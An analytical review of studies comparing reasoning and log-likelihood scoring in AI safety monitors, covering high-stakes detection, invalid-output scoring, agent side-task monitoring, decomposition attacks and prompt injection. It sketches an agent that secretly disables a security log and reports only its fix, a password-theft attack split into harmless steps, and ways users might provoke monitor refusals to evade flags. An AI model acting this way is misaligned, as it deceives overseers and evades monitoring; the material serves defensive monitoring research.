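| Default | "high-stakes" or "low-stakes", after "The given conversation is" | Before the conversation | Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B |
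| Single-word | "high" or "low" | Before the conversation | Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B |
| Prompt-at-end | "high" or "low" | After the conversation | Gemma-3-1B |
| Single-letter | "A" or "B" | Before the conversation | None |

Llama is Meta's family of open models and Gemma is Google's. The number at the end of each name gives the size in billions of parameters.

McKenzie and colleagues chose each model's template by its average AUROC on the development data, which consisted of 1,908 conversations from four of the six datasets. The other two, Mental Health and Aya Redteaming, had no development data, so they did not influence the choice. They made the selection on an earlier version of the datasets, and some models' templates were not the best ones on the final version.

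The choice of template made a large difference to AUROC, especially for the smaller models. A small monitor that does poorly with a single prompt may therefore be failing because of the wording. The log-likelihood results below come from prompts chosen because they outperformed the alternatives.

McKenzie and colleagues do not print the wording of their scratchpad prompt for chain-of-thought classification, and they put much less work into tuning it.

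### Results by size and family

McKenzie and colleagues report the following AUROC values. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3, a large open Chinese model, only with reasoning.

| Model | Log-likelihood scoring | Chain of thought | Change with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.766 | 0.544 (77.3% invalid) | −0.222 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.713 | 0.597 (35.3% invalid) | −0.116 |
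| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.916 | 0.901 | −0.015 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.908 | 0.959 | +0.051 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.945 | 0.955 | +0.010 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.970 | 0.928 | −0.042 |
| DeepSeek V3 | – | 0.958 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 0.960 | – |

Both 1-billion-parameter models scored close to 0.5, the level of random guessing, when they reasoned before answering, partly because so many of their outputs contained no usable verdict. They were mediocre but clearly better than chance when a program read their probabilities directly.

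Size does not predict which method performs better among models with at least 8 billion parameters. Log-likelihood scoring was slightly ahead at 8 billion, reasoning was ahead at 12 and 27 billion, and log-likelihood scoring was ahead again at 70 billion. The two methods have nearly equal averages across these four models, 0.935 for log-likelihood scoring and 0.936 for reasoning.

The split follows model family more closely than model size. All three Llama models did worse with reasoning, while the two larger Gemma models did better. Gemma's training may make its written reasoning more useful for this task, or the scratchpad prompt may happen to suit it. The effects of family and size can't be separated here, because the data include no Llama model between 8 and 70 billion parameters and no Gemma model above 27 billion.

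Log-likelihood scoring improved more consistently with model size than reasoning did. In both the Llama and Gemma families, its AUROC rose with every step up in size. With reasoning, the Llama models also improved with size, but Gemma-3-27B did no better than Gemma-3-12B. Four very different models, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Sonnet 4, scored between 0.955 and 0.960 with reasoning.

The labels might explain this plateau, since even an excellent monitor will sometimes disagree with GPT-4o. But Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.970 without reasoning, so if that figure is correct, the labels do not impose a limit of 0.96. The plateau might also arise because written verdicts distinguish less finely between conversations than probabilities do, which produces ties and lowers AUROC.

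### How much of the difference could be chance

McKenzie and colleagues give no error bars for this comparison. They argue that error bars make no sense for the prompted baselines in their main results because log-likelihood scoring is deterministic. Deterministic scoring does rule out variation between repeated runs on the same conversations, but the results could still differ on another sample of conversations. A reasoning monitor can also vary between runs if it samples its tokens at random.

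If each AUROC in the table is an average over the six test sets, as in the paper's main results, the standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUROC, applied to the sizes of those sets, gives each average a standard error of roughly 0.005 to 0.007 for the larger models. Chance could then easily produce differences of up to 0.015 or 0.02 between the two methods if their errors were independent. Because both methods judge the same conversations, the differences that chance could easily produce are probably somewhat smaller.

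By this estimate, the choice of conversations could explain the differences for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B, but not the gain of 0.051 for Gemma-3-12B or the loss of 0.042 for Llama-3.3-70B. The uncertainty would be smaller without MTS Dialog, which has only 86 conversations but counts for a sixth of the average and contributes about two thirds of its variance.

### Conflicting figures for two Llama models

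Elsewhere in the appendix, McKenzie and colleagues report scores of 0.929 for the prompted Llama-3.3-70B baseline and 0.877 for the prompted Llama-3.1-8B baseline. The corresponding scores in the comparison with reasoning are 0.970 and 0.916.

This changes the result for both models. Llama-3.3-70B's score of 0.928 with reasoning would tie with its log-likelihood score of 0.929 instead of clearly losing to it. Llama-3.1-8B would gain 0.024 from reasoning over its log-likelihood score of 0.877, where it previously lost 0.015. The highest score in the table would be Claude Sonnet 4's 0.960 and would no longer come from log-likelihood scoring. If the Gemma figures stay the same, the log-likelihood average over the four larger models would fall from 0.935 to 0.915, which is 0.021 below the average for reasoning.

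The paper does not explain the difference. Random variation is unlikely to be the cause, because log-likelihood scoring gives the same result every time for the same model, prompt and conversation. Something else probably changed between the two calculations, such as the conversations, the template or the averaging method.

Two clues may help explain why the figures differ, but neither is conclusive. First, McKenzie and colleagues state in their main results that their activation probes outperform the prompted Llama-3.1-8B. The probes averaged about 0.916, which is higher than a baseline of 0.877 but not one of 0.916, so the main results may use the lower figures. Second, the gap between the higher and lower figures is similar for both models, at 0.041 for one and 0.039 for the other. This would be natural if the higher figures came from an easier set of conversations. The development data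 may have been easier, since the best probe scored above 0.95 on it. But this is speculation, and a different template or averaging method could also have raised both figures.

The differences in the table are valid if both methods judged the same conversations, even if all the scores are higher than they would be on the main test sets. If only the log-likelihood figures came from easier data, the table makes reasoning look worse than it is. The code and data are public, so someone could check by rerunning the two Llama models. Until then, this paper is weak evidence that reasoning harms large Llama monitors. The failures of the 1-billion-parameter models are much less in doubt, because a shift of 0.04 would not close gaps of 0.116 and 0.222.

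### Prompts that favour one method and labels that may favour the other

The unequal tuning of the prompts favours log-likelihood scoring. McKenzie and colleagues chose each model's log-likelihood prompt from four candidates, and for four of the six test sets the development data came from the same source as the test data. They cite their "extensively optimized prompting baseline" to help explain why prompting did better in their tests than in a study by Tillman and Mossing, where some activation probes beat it. A comparable search for a good reasoning prompt might well have raised the chain-of-thought scores, and might also have reduced the number of invalid outputs from the smallest models.

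The labels, however, may favor chain-of-thought monitors, because GPT-4o also had to write a reason before it gave its stakes score. A monitor that reasons may arrive at the same considerations as GPT-4o. For the construction-site message, both might write that accidents on building sites can be fatal and then give a high score, while a monitor that answers immediately might give more weight to the angry tone. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning could then come from imitating how GPT-4o produced the labels.

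This concern is plausible, but McKenzie and colleagues did not test it. A test could have GPT-4o label the same conversations without giving a reason, then check whether reasoning monitors perform worse relative to other monitors. Human labels would be better still. The existing human ratings show that GPT-4o's labels are sensible overall, but about 120 examples are too few to detect a bias of a few hundredths in AUROC.

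It is unclear which of the two effects is larger, and both may vary between models. If small models are more sensitive to the wording of a prompt, the lack of tuning may have hurt their reasoning most.

### Strict thresholds and calibration

McKenzie and colleagues report that the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, using log-likelihood scoring, detected about 55% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. They give only AUROC for the comparison with reasoning, so it is unknown whether any of the models would detect more at that false-positive rate by reasoning first.

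If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, this monitor would correctly flag 55 of them and wrongly flag 99 others. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that most of the prompted and fine-tuned monitors are unsuitable for use on their own if false positives directly affect users.

Most of the prompted baselines were also relatively poorly calibrated. When McKenzie and colleagues plotted the log-likelihood scores against GPT-4o's labels, the scores often did not match the actual share of high-stakes conversations. Poor calibration matters for their cascade because it averages the scores of a probe and a prompted monitor, which they acknowledge assumes that the two scores are on comparable scales.

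### Is reasoning impractical in real time?

McKenzie and colleagues consider chain-of-thought prompting impractical for real-time monitoring because generating the reasoning takes too much time and computation, and because small models often fail to return a valid output.

Their data test only the second reason. Neither of the 1-billion-parameter models would be usable as a reasoning monitor with this prompt, since their invalid rates were 77.3% and 35.3%. The larger models all reached an AUROC above 0.9 with reasoning, so for them the argument depends entirely on time and computation.

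McKenzie and colleagues do not report how long a verdict takes. They give running times only for whole experiments, such as less than an hour for each of the larger prompted models on each dataset. They compare compute by estimating the number of operations, counting only the tokens a model reads. This works for log-likelihood scoring, where the answers add almost no computation, but it leaves out the text that a reasoning monitor has to write. Timings from other sources, at more than 2 seconds for 200 tokens on an A100, support the objection to delay much better than anything in this paper.

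The objection that reasoning takes too much computation is weaker, because reasoning can let an operator use a smaller model. Suppose Gemma-3-12B reads an average HH-RLHF conversation of 276 tokens and writes 200 tokens of reasoning. By the paper's estimates of operations per token, this takes about 12 trillion operations, not counting the instructions. Llama-3.3-70B needs about 39 trillion just to read the conversation. The smaller model uses less than a third of the computation and reaches an AUROC of 0.959, compared with 0.970 or 0.929 for the larger one.

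But log-likelihood scoring with Llama-3.3-70B would be faster. By Erdil's formula, Gemma-3-12B would take about 3 seconds to generate its reasoning on one A100. Llama-3.3-70B is too large for a single A100, but two could process the conversation in less than a tenth of a second if they split the work perfectly. An operator who reviews conversations overnight would have good reason to choose Gemma-3-12B with reasoning, but log-likelihood scoring with Llama-3.3-70B would be better for blocking a reply before the user sees it.

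Scoring could take even less computation if Llama-3.3-70B is also the model that responds to the user. McKenzie and colleagues suggest keeping the conversation in its original format and asking about the stakes at the end. The model could then reuse its earlier computation on the conversation and process only the question and the two answers. They did not try this and note that it is unclear how much it would affect accuracy.

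## Why small models fail to return a verdict, and what that does to measured accuracy

With reasoning, Llama-3.2-1B failed to return a usable verdict on 77.3% of the test conversations and Gemma-3-1B on 35.3%. McKenzie and colleagues report far lower rates for much more capable models: 2.8% for DeepSeek V3 and 0.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. They do not break down the small models' failures by type or say how they scored the invalid outputs, and the scoring greatly affects what the AUROC values mean.

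### What an invalid output looks like

The scratchpad prompt for the construction-site message requires a last line of "VERDICT: high" or "VERDICT: low", and the output can go wrong in at least six ways.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing tag | The model never closes the scratchpad, so the parser treats "VERDICT: high" as part of the reasoning |
| Unlisted label | "VERDICT: moderately high" |
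| Token limit reached | "Accidents on building sites can be fatal, and the sender may also" |
| Repetition | "The site is dangerous. The site is dangerous. The site is" |
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with this." |
| Reply to the message | "You should report this to the site manager right away." |

*Refining Input Guardrails* (Kazemi Rad, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) prompted four open models with at least 7 billion parameters to detect malicious requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. One of the models, Llama 3 8B, sometimes answered the request it was supposed to classify, which is a natural failure for a model trained mostly to answer users.

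When a model gives a label that is not on the list, the label is often close to one that is. *Pramana* (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in the steps of a school of Indian logic, and its parser rejected six of ten test outputs. Three lacked a required section, and the other three contained an unlisted label, such as "vipratipatti_samshaya" instead of "vipratipatti", which a person would have understood immediately. The test had only ten outputs and the task was unrelated to monitoring, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

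A more lenient parser can recover a verdict from some of these outputs. It could accept "moderately high" as "high", or search the whole text for a label such as "high-stakes". But it might then misclassify a sentence like "This would be low-stakes if nobody were in danger." Refusals and loops would still fail to parse because they contain no verdict.

### Longer outputs, more chances to fail

A model that reasons has to keep to the format for hundreds of tokens. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of starting an error that the output never recovers from. A 10-token answer then fails 1% of the time, a 200-token answer 18% and a 1,000-token answer 63%. Real errors are less regular, since a refusal usually comes in the first few words and a loop becomes harder to leave the longer it runs.

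*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) provides some evidence on whether longer reasoning leads to more invalid answers. The paper trained models to pick the correct program from a list of two to five. On the test set closest to the training data, the 7-billion-parameter model trained without long reasoning always returned a valid choice. When trained with reasoning budgets of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, it gave invalid outputs 1.4% and 1.6% of the time, and with 16,000 tokens the rate rose to 7.1%. The 1.5-billion-parameter versions showed no such trend, and their invalid rates all stayed below 1%.

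Length is not the whole explanation. When Kazemi Rad and colleagues added an instruction to explain briefly before the verdict, the share of invalid outputs fell for three of their four models and rose only for Llama 2 13B. Perhaps the models tended to comment on the request anyway, and the new prompt gave the comment a place in the expected format. Models can also fail when the prompt doesn't ask for reasoning. In early 2025, evaluators tried several Llama models as harm classifiers with a prompt that asked only for a label, harmful or benign. They left these models out of their benchmark because the models did not answer the question more than half of the time.

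### Why log-likelihood scoring always returns a number

Log-likelihood scoring cannot produce an invalid output, because a language model assigns some probability to every sequence of tokens, including both fixed answers, but the resulting score can still be meaningless. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) read the verdicts of two safety classifiers from their token probabilities. One classifier writes two line breaks before its verdict. When the program took the probabilities from the first position, the two labels had almost no probability there, and this classifier, which blocks almost everything, appeared to block nothing. Zhang and colleagues now report the total probability of the two labels for every run and treat a value well below 1 as a format failure.

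This check is worth copying, but the threshold should be lower for a general model than for a trained classifier. When a general model might well refuse, the two answers can have a low total probability, such as the 0.40 in the construction-site example, but comparing them can still be informative.

### How invalid outputs change AUROC

Suppose a monitor gives only yes-or-no verdicts. Among its valid outputs, let t be the share of high-stakes conversations that it flags and f the share of low-stakes ones. A random high-stakes conversation scores above a random low-stakes one with probability t(1 − f). They tie with probability tf + (1 − t)(1 − f), and ties count as half. The AUROC on valid outputs is therefore

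A = t(1 − f) + ½[tf + (1 − t)(1 − f)] = 0.5 + (t − f) / 2

For example, A is 0.70 when t = 0.8 and f = 0.4. Suppose a share q of the outputs in each class is invalid. The effect on A depends on how those outputs are scored.

If the researcher drops the invalid outputs, the measured AUROC is simply A. If the researcher counts them as negative, the monitor flags only (1 − q)t of the high-stakes conversations and (1 − q)f of the low-stakes ones, so

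AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − q)(A − 0.5)

Counting them all as positive, or replacing each with a coin flip, gives the same result.

The third rule assigns invalid outputs a score of 0.5, halfway between no and yes. Both outputs in a pair are valid with probability (1 − q)², and these pairs contribute A on average. Both are invalid with probability q², which makes a tie worth 0.5. The mixed pairs come in two kinds, each with probability q(1 − q). If only the high-stakes output is invalid, it wins when the other verdict is "low", with probability 1 − f. If only the low-stakes output is invalid, the high-stakes one wins with probability t. The two add up to 1 − f + t, which equals 2A. The total is

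AUROC = (1 − q)²A + 2q(1 − q)A + 0.5q² = 0.5 + (1 − q²)(A − 0.5)

If A = 0.70 and half of the outputs are invalid, dropping the invalid outputs gives a measured AUROC of 0.70, scoring them at the midpoint gives 0.65, and counting them as negative gives 0.60.

### Were the small models' valid verdicts any good?

Solving the same formulas for A gives the accuracy on valid outputs. McKenzie and colleagues report AUROC values of 0.544 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.597 for Gemma-3-1B with reasoning, which imply the following accuracies.

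| Rule for invalid outputs | A for Llama-3.2-1B | A for Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Score them at the midpoint | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Count them as negative | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Log-likelihood scoring, for comparison | 0.77 | 0.71 |

All the implied values are below the log-likelihood scores. Under these assumptions, invalid outputs alone do not explain why the small models did worse with reasoning.

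However, invalid outputs may explain most of the drop in AUROC for Llama-3.2-1B. If its valid verdicts had been as good as its log-likelihood scores, which had an AUROC of 0.766, counting the invalid outputs as negative would have reduced the AUROC to 0.560. The reported figure is only 0.016 lower.

The rest could arise because a yes-or-no verdict carries less information than a score. If the log-likelihood scores, suitably rescaled, followed bell curves of equal width for the two classes, converting them to yes or no at the best threshold would lower the AUROC from 0.766 to about 0.70 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.713 to about 0.65 for Gemma-3-1B. These estimates almost exactly match the third row of the table.

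The meaning of the drop depends on how McKenzie and colleagues scored invalid outputs. If they counted those outputs as negative, lost verdicts and the coarseness of yes-or-no answers can account for the whole drop, and there is no sign that reasoning made the models' judgements worse. If they dropped the invalid outputs or put them at the midpoint, the valid verdicts were worse than the same models' probabilities, even after allowing for coarseness. The paper does not specify the scoring rule or whether the verdicts were yes-or-no or graded. The public code should settle both questions and is worth checking before relying on these two figures.

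Arithmetic rules out some ways of scoring invalid outputs. If every invalid output had counted as an error, Llama-3.2-1B could not have exceeded 0.227, even if all its valid verdicts were correct. Finely graded scores with invalid outputs ranked below all valid ones are also unlikely, because the factor in the formula would then be (1 − q)², and a monitor with Llama's invalid rate would reach only 0.526 even if its valid scores were perfect.

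All of this is approximate, for three reasons:

- The published AUROC values are averages over six datasets, but the paper gives only one invalid rate per model. If that rate pools all the conversations, HH-RLHF contributes 46% of them but only a sixth of the average AUROC.
- A high invalid rate magnifies small errors. For Llama-3.2-1B, solving for A under the negative rule means dividing by 0.227, so an error of 0.01 in the published AUROC changes A by 0.04.
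- Invalid outputs may be more common in one class. Refusals probably occur more often on high-stakes conversations, since some of these contain harmful requests. If invalid outputs count as negative, a difference of five or six percentage points between the classes would be enough to lower Llama's expected 0.560 to about the reported 0.544.

### Other scoring conventions

*QuickScope* (2026) searches benchmarks for questions that a model reliably gets wrong, and it counts unparseable answers as correct so that the search does not pursue formatting errors. This rule makes sense for that search, but it would greatly inflate a monitor's measured accuracy. Llama-3.2-1B would score 0.89 even if its valid verdicts were coin flips.

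Results from Venkatkrishna and colleagues show how a lenient scoring rule can hide a model's failure to return a verdict. One of their 1.5-billion-parameter models returned a valid choice only 43% of the time, because its output often degenerated into text that never ended. The model looked good on their measure of ranking quality, which in effect treated an unparseable comparison as a tie, similar to midpoint scoring. On their other measure, which counted unparseable outputs as wrong, it picked the right program in 21% of cases, compared with 32% for random guessing.

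Dropping the invalid outputs would have been just as misleading. The model was right in about 49% of the cases where it returned a valid choice, slightly more often than the best 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in the study, which almost always finished and scored 45%. The weaker model probably completed its reasoning mainly on easier problems. Dropping invalid outputs would also overstate the accuracy of a monitor that finishes only on easy conversations. Venkatkrishna and colleagues recommend reporting the share of valid outputs next to the ranking measure, and monitoring papers should report it next to AUROC.

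### What an operator can do

An operator also needs a rule for handling invalid outputs. Flagging them makes a low false-positive rate hard to reach. If DeepSeek V3's 2.8% were spread evenly over both classes, flagging them would alone exceed a 1% false-positive limit, while Claude Sonnet 4's 0.1% would fit within it. Letting them pass is dangerous if users can learn to provoke them, for example by adding text that makes the monitor refuse. It is better to prevent invalid outputs, and there are several ways to do this.

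With **constrained decoding**, the program allows only tokens that fit the required format at each step. After "VERDICT:", for example, it would permit only "high" and "low". This takes almost no extra computation and rules out unlisted labels, but it doesn't make the verdict sensible. If the model was about to refuse, the program still outputs whichever label is more probable. With single-token labels and no reasoning, this is equivalent to rounding the log-likelihood score to yes or no. The model may also never reach the label, so the program has to end the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and insert "VERDICT:" itself.

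With a prefilled answer, the program writes the beginning of the response and the model continues from there. Starting the response with "VERDICT:" makes the model less likely to refuse or reply to the user, and it takes almost no extra compute, but it also removes the reasoning. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) does this on purpose, prefilling the marker that ends a model's reasoning so that the model answers at once. To keep the reasoning, the program can prefill only the opening of the scratchpad, which helps against immediate refusals but not against loops. Both versions require an interface that accepts a partly written response.

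The trained monitor of Yu and colleagues writes its answer tag before any supporting evidence, so the system can act on the answer without waiting for the explanation, and it still has a verdict if the explanation runs on or breaks off. However, the explanation can no longer improve the verdict. This may be a small loss for some trained monitors. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a reasoning guard wrote several different chains of reasoning about the same inputs, and two chains led to different verdicts on only 2.5% of text inputs.

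Retries add delay, and they work worst for the models that most often fail to return a verdict. If attempts were independent, Gemma-3-1B would need about 1.5 attempts per verdict on average, and fewer than 1% of conversations would still lack a verdict after five attempts. Llama-3.2-1B would need 4.4 on average, and 28% of conversations would still lack a verdict after five. In practice the attempts are not independent, because a message that causes one refusal will probably cause another. If the program always picks the most probable token, a retry with the same prompt should produce the same output.

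Kazemi Rad and colleagues reduced Llama 3 8B's invalid outputs from 16.8% to 0.3% by fine-tuning it on 400 queries. They first trained the model on corrected explanations and verdicts, then on pairs of good and bad responses. Training took about three hours on a server with eight A100s, but people also had to correct or annotate the responses by hand. The tuned models tended to repeat themselves, so the team ended the training examples with a marker for the program to stop at. The false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 0.8%. Another tuned version wrongly flagged users who mentioned a disability when asking for account help, perhaps because many jailbreaks also begin with a personal story.

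To score the label after the reasoning, the program lets the model reason up to a limit, inserts "VERDICT:" and compares the probabilities of "high" and "low". This gives every conversation a score and adds one short pass after the reasoning. However, as Martin and Roger describe, the score no longer reflects how close the case was. If the reasoning consists of a refusal or a loop, the score may mean very little.

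For a small untuned model, a simpler fallback is to use the ordinary log-likelihood score whenever the reasoning returns no verdict. The program scores the conversation again without the failed reasoning, using a method that is at least known to beat chance. At Llama-3.2-1B's invalid rate, though, the fallback would decide three quarters of the cases, so the operator might as well use it for all of them.

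### Do newer small models still fail?

The 1-billion-parameter models that McKenzie and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and small models have improved since. No one seems to have published invalid rates for small models from 2026 used as prompted monitors, so evidence about them has to come from other tasks.

Even OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, a compact commercial model from 2025, sometimes failed to give its answer in an accepted format. In *QuickScope*, it had to reason step by step and put its final answer in a marked box, though the parser also accepted some other common forms, such as "Answer:" followed by the answer. The parser still found no valid answer in 9% of responses on a set of grid puzzles and 8% on a second benchmark. The rate for a monitor could well be lower, because some of the puzzles required a description of a path, which is harder to format than "high" or "low".

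The program-checking models of Venkatkrishna and colleagues are closer in size to the failing monitors, and even those with 1.5 billion parameters can reliably return a verdict after suitable training. When training rewarded correct choices and penalised format violations in the model's own new outputs, fewer than 1% of outputs were invalid. The figure was 27% when the model trained only on its correct outputs, and 57% when it trained on pairs of good and bad outputs collected in advance. At 7 billion parameters, those last two figures fell to 15% and 6%.

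The problem therefore probably persists for small models that an operator only prompts, although failure rates as high as 77% may well no longer occur. It looks largely solvable if the operator trains the monitor, but that requires the training data that prompting was supposed to make unnecessary.

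## Other controlled tests of whether reasoning improves detection

McKenzie and colleagues found that neither method was consistently better among models large enough to return a verdict. Results on other tasks are also mixed, but the differences mostly depend on the task. Reasoning clearly helped monitors find side tasks hidden in the work of AI agents. When users split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, reasoning slightly helped one model and slightly hurt another. It made no difference when a trained safety classifier judged ordinary harmful content.

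Only the test with hidden side tasks compared reasoning with token probabilities. The other two compared reasoning with a verdict the model wrote out without reasoning, so they are weaker evidence about log-likelihood scoring.

### Side tasks hidden in an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a terminal or an email account. Martin and Roger tested monitors on transcripts in which an agent receives a coding task and either completes it faithfully or also does something nobody requested. The monitors were models from Qwen3, an open family that can answer immediately or reason at length first, using a built-in mode called extended thinking.

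Martin and Roger compared the one-token score with the 0-to-100 score that the model writes after reasoning. Both prompts used the same description of misbehaviour and differed only in the final instruction. Reasoning before scoring improved detection, and using several runs per transcript improved it further. They describe the untrained model as "much more capable with thinking enabled", and Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.84 in that mode.

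The prompts were therefore better matched than those of McKenzie and colleagues, who selected the best of four prompts for log-likelihood scoring but not for reasoning. The comparison still doesn't isolate reasoning, because the reasoning monitor also gives its score as a written number instead of a probability. This difference is unlikely to explain the advantage of reasoning, since written numbers usually distinguish less finely between cases than probabilities do.

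Thinking probably helps because the task takes several steps. The monitor is prompted to look for discrepancies between what the user requested, what the agent did and what it reported. Suppose a user asks for a fix to a failing test, and the agent fixes it but also turns off a security log and reports only the fix. Turning off a log can be a normal part of a job, so the monitor has to recall the request, notice the change to the log, work out that the fix did not require it, and check whether the agent mentioned it. A monitor that reasons can write down each finding and use it in the next step, while one that gives a one-token score has to do all of this in a single pass.

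Thinking was unreliable, however. When the untrained model reasoned about the same transcript eight times, it mentioned the side task in only some runs. This probably explains part of why repeated runs help, because the model may notice in one run what it misses in another.

### Harmful goals split into harmless steps

In a decomposition attack, a user divides a harmful goal into requests that each look acceptable. In one transcript from *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), the goal is to steal passwords. The user asks an agent to look up a company's employee portal, draft an email in the style of its IT department, open an email account, send the message to staff and save the replies.

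Pramod and colleagues tested four monitoring prompts on such transcripts, each with and without chain of thought. The plain version had the model write a probability of harm straight away, with a limit of 30 tokens. The reasoning version had it reason first, with a limit of 600 tokens. The monitor gave five answers after every user message and tool output. These were averaged, and the highest average became the transcript's score. The models were Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token, and Qwen3.6 27B.

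The AUROC values were as follows.

| Prompt | Gemma 4, plain | Gemma 4, reasoning | Qwen3.6, plain | Qwen3.6, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.945 | 0.958 | 0.966 | 0.962 |
| Instruction with a list of harm categories | 0.937 | 0.958 | 0.965 | 0.945 |
| Eight examples of split-up questions | 0.839 | 0.875 | 0.922 | 0.898 |
| Eight examples of agent tasks | 0.907 | 0.925 | 0.939 | 0.923 |

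On Gemma, reasoning raised AUROC by 0.013 to 0.036 and multiplied output tokens by 49 to 80. On Qwen3.6, it lowered AUROC by 0.004 to 0.024 and multiplied output tokens by 38 to 113.

The smallest of these differences could be due to chance. For two similar monitors on Gemma, the 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.01 to either side. On each model, the results for all four prompts moved in the same direction, which makes the pattern more credible, although the prompts are not independent tests because they were run on the same transcripts.

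Changing the model or the prompt improved the monitor more than adding reasoning did. Qwen3.6 without reasoning beat Gemma with reasoning on every prompt. It needs more computation per token, but it does not have to write hundreds of tokens before each verdict. On Gemma without reasoning, replacing the examples of split-up questions with the bare instruction raised AUROC by 0.106, about three times the largest gain from chain of thought.

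Even much longer reasoning did not improve Qwen3.6's detection. A fifth prompt had the model list up to five hypotheses about the user's goal and give each a probability. With this prompt, the model wrote about 52,600 output tokens per transcript and reached an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.966 for the plain instruction.

The prompts come from earlier work by Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025), who also created the split-up tasks. According to Pramod and colleagues, the earlier team tested ten models as monitors and found that a small model with worked examples or chain of thought in its prompt beat reasoning models at a fraction of the cost. But with the newer models, both example prompts did worse than the bare instruction. Pramod and colleagues also kept the original monitor's rule for refusals, which counts any reply containing the word "sorry" as a detection.

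One explanation for the surprisingly small effect of reasoning is that many of these decomposition attacks can be detected without several steps of inference. Pramod and colleagues also ran a monitor that was given only the agent's current message, wrote two or three sentences about it and gave a score. It could not connect the steps of an attack, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.904 on Gemma, compared with 0.960 for a monitor that was given the whole conversation. Most of the harmful transcripts must therefore contain at least one message that looks suspicious by itself. In many transcripts, the agent did something plainly harmful several requests before the final one.

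### Does reasoning improve the timing of a flag?

A live monitor also has to flag an attack at the right moment. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window that starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends with the action that completes the user's goal. An earlier flag interrupts work that is still harmless, and a later one cannot stop the attack.

With at most 10% of harmless transcripts flagged, Gemma's first flag fell inside the window in 13.6% of attacks with the plain instruction and 26.1% with reasoning added. With the list of harm categories, reasoning raised the share from 6.4% to 24.2%. On Qwen3.6, reasoning lowered the share from 23.3% to 21.0% with the plain instruction and from 22.3% to 7.3% with the list. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early.

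The seemingly substantial gain on Gemma depends on the threshold. Pramod and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise this measure on the test transcripts. When they fixed the threshold in advance, the plain instruction's score on Gemma fell from 13.6% to 2.6%. They do not report the same check for the reasoning version, whose score might fall just as steeply.

### Reasoning about the wrong question

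Reasoning cannot make up for missing information. Pramod and colleagues showed this with prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants an instruction in a document or email that the agent will read. Every transcript in their test contained a planted instruction, which the agent obeyed in the harmful transcripts and ignored in the harmless ones.

The four prompts from the decomposition test include only user messages and tool outputs, so the monitor never sees the agent's replies or actions. Both classes contain the planted instruction, and the monitor has little other evidence to use. AUROC was 0.511 on Gemma and 0.617 on Qwen3.6 with the plain instruction, and 0.585 and 0.615 with reasoning.

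A revised prompt included the agent's messages and asked whether the agent's latest action was malicious. Without chain of thought, this prompt raised AUROC to 0.852 on Gemma and 0.987 on Qwen3.6. It adds only input tokens, so it causes far less delay than reasoning would.

The wording of the question matters even when the monitor can read the whole conversation. Two other monitors had this access, and both wrote two or three sentences before giving a score. On Gemma, the monitor that rated the overall intention of the tasks reached 0.521, and the one that rated the agent's current action reached 0.985. Every transcript contained a malicious instruction, so it was reasonable to rate the overall intention as suspicious in all of them.

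An operator whose monitor performs poorly should therefore check what it can see and what the prompt asks before adding chain of thought.

### Ordinary harmful content and unfamiliar rules

Some safety classifiers can either reason first or answer immediately, so the two modes can be compared using the same weights. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, built one at NVIDIA by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on labelled prompts and responses. For half of the training examples, the model learned to reproduce reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, before giving the label, and for the rest it learned to give the label directly. A marker at the start of the prompt selects the mode.

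They measured accuracy with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful cases caught). For example, a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.90 give an F1 of 2 × 0.80 × 0.90 / 1.70 = 0.847. For comparison, they also trained classifiers that worked in only one mode.

| Training | Mode in use | Ordinary safety tests | DynaGuardrail | CoSA |
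|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | No reasoning | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.818 |
| Full reasoning | Reasoning | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.882 |
| One-sentence reasoning | Reasoning | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.837 |
| Both modes | No reasoning | 0.847 | 0.877 | 0.832 |
| Both modes | Reasoning | 0.846 | 0.870 | 0.865 |

The classifier that could run with or without reasoning scored practically the same in both modes on the ordinary safety tests. These tests mostly require the model to recognise kinds of harmful content it was trained on, and many of the cases are easy. When Sreedhar and colleagues ran a reasoning classifier four times on each of its training prompts, it gave the correct label all four times for 85% of the prompts.

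The other two tests give the classifier a policy it did not see in training. Reasoning did not help on DynaGuardrail, which includes bans on financial and tax advice and has general safety rules that overlap with the training data. On CoSA, F1 rose from 0.832 to 0.865 with reasoning. CoSA's policies can contradict what the classifier learned, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a film script. The score varied by only about 0.01 between runs, so random token sampling probably does not explain the gain, though other policies might produce a different gap.

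CoSA requires more steps than recognising a slur, because the classifier has to find the relevant rule, determine that it overrides the usual one and apply it to the case. Full reasoning did much better than a single sentence on this test (0.882 compared with 0.837), whereas the two did equally well on ordinary content.

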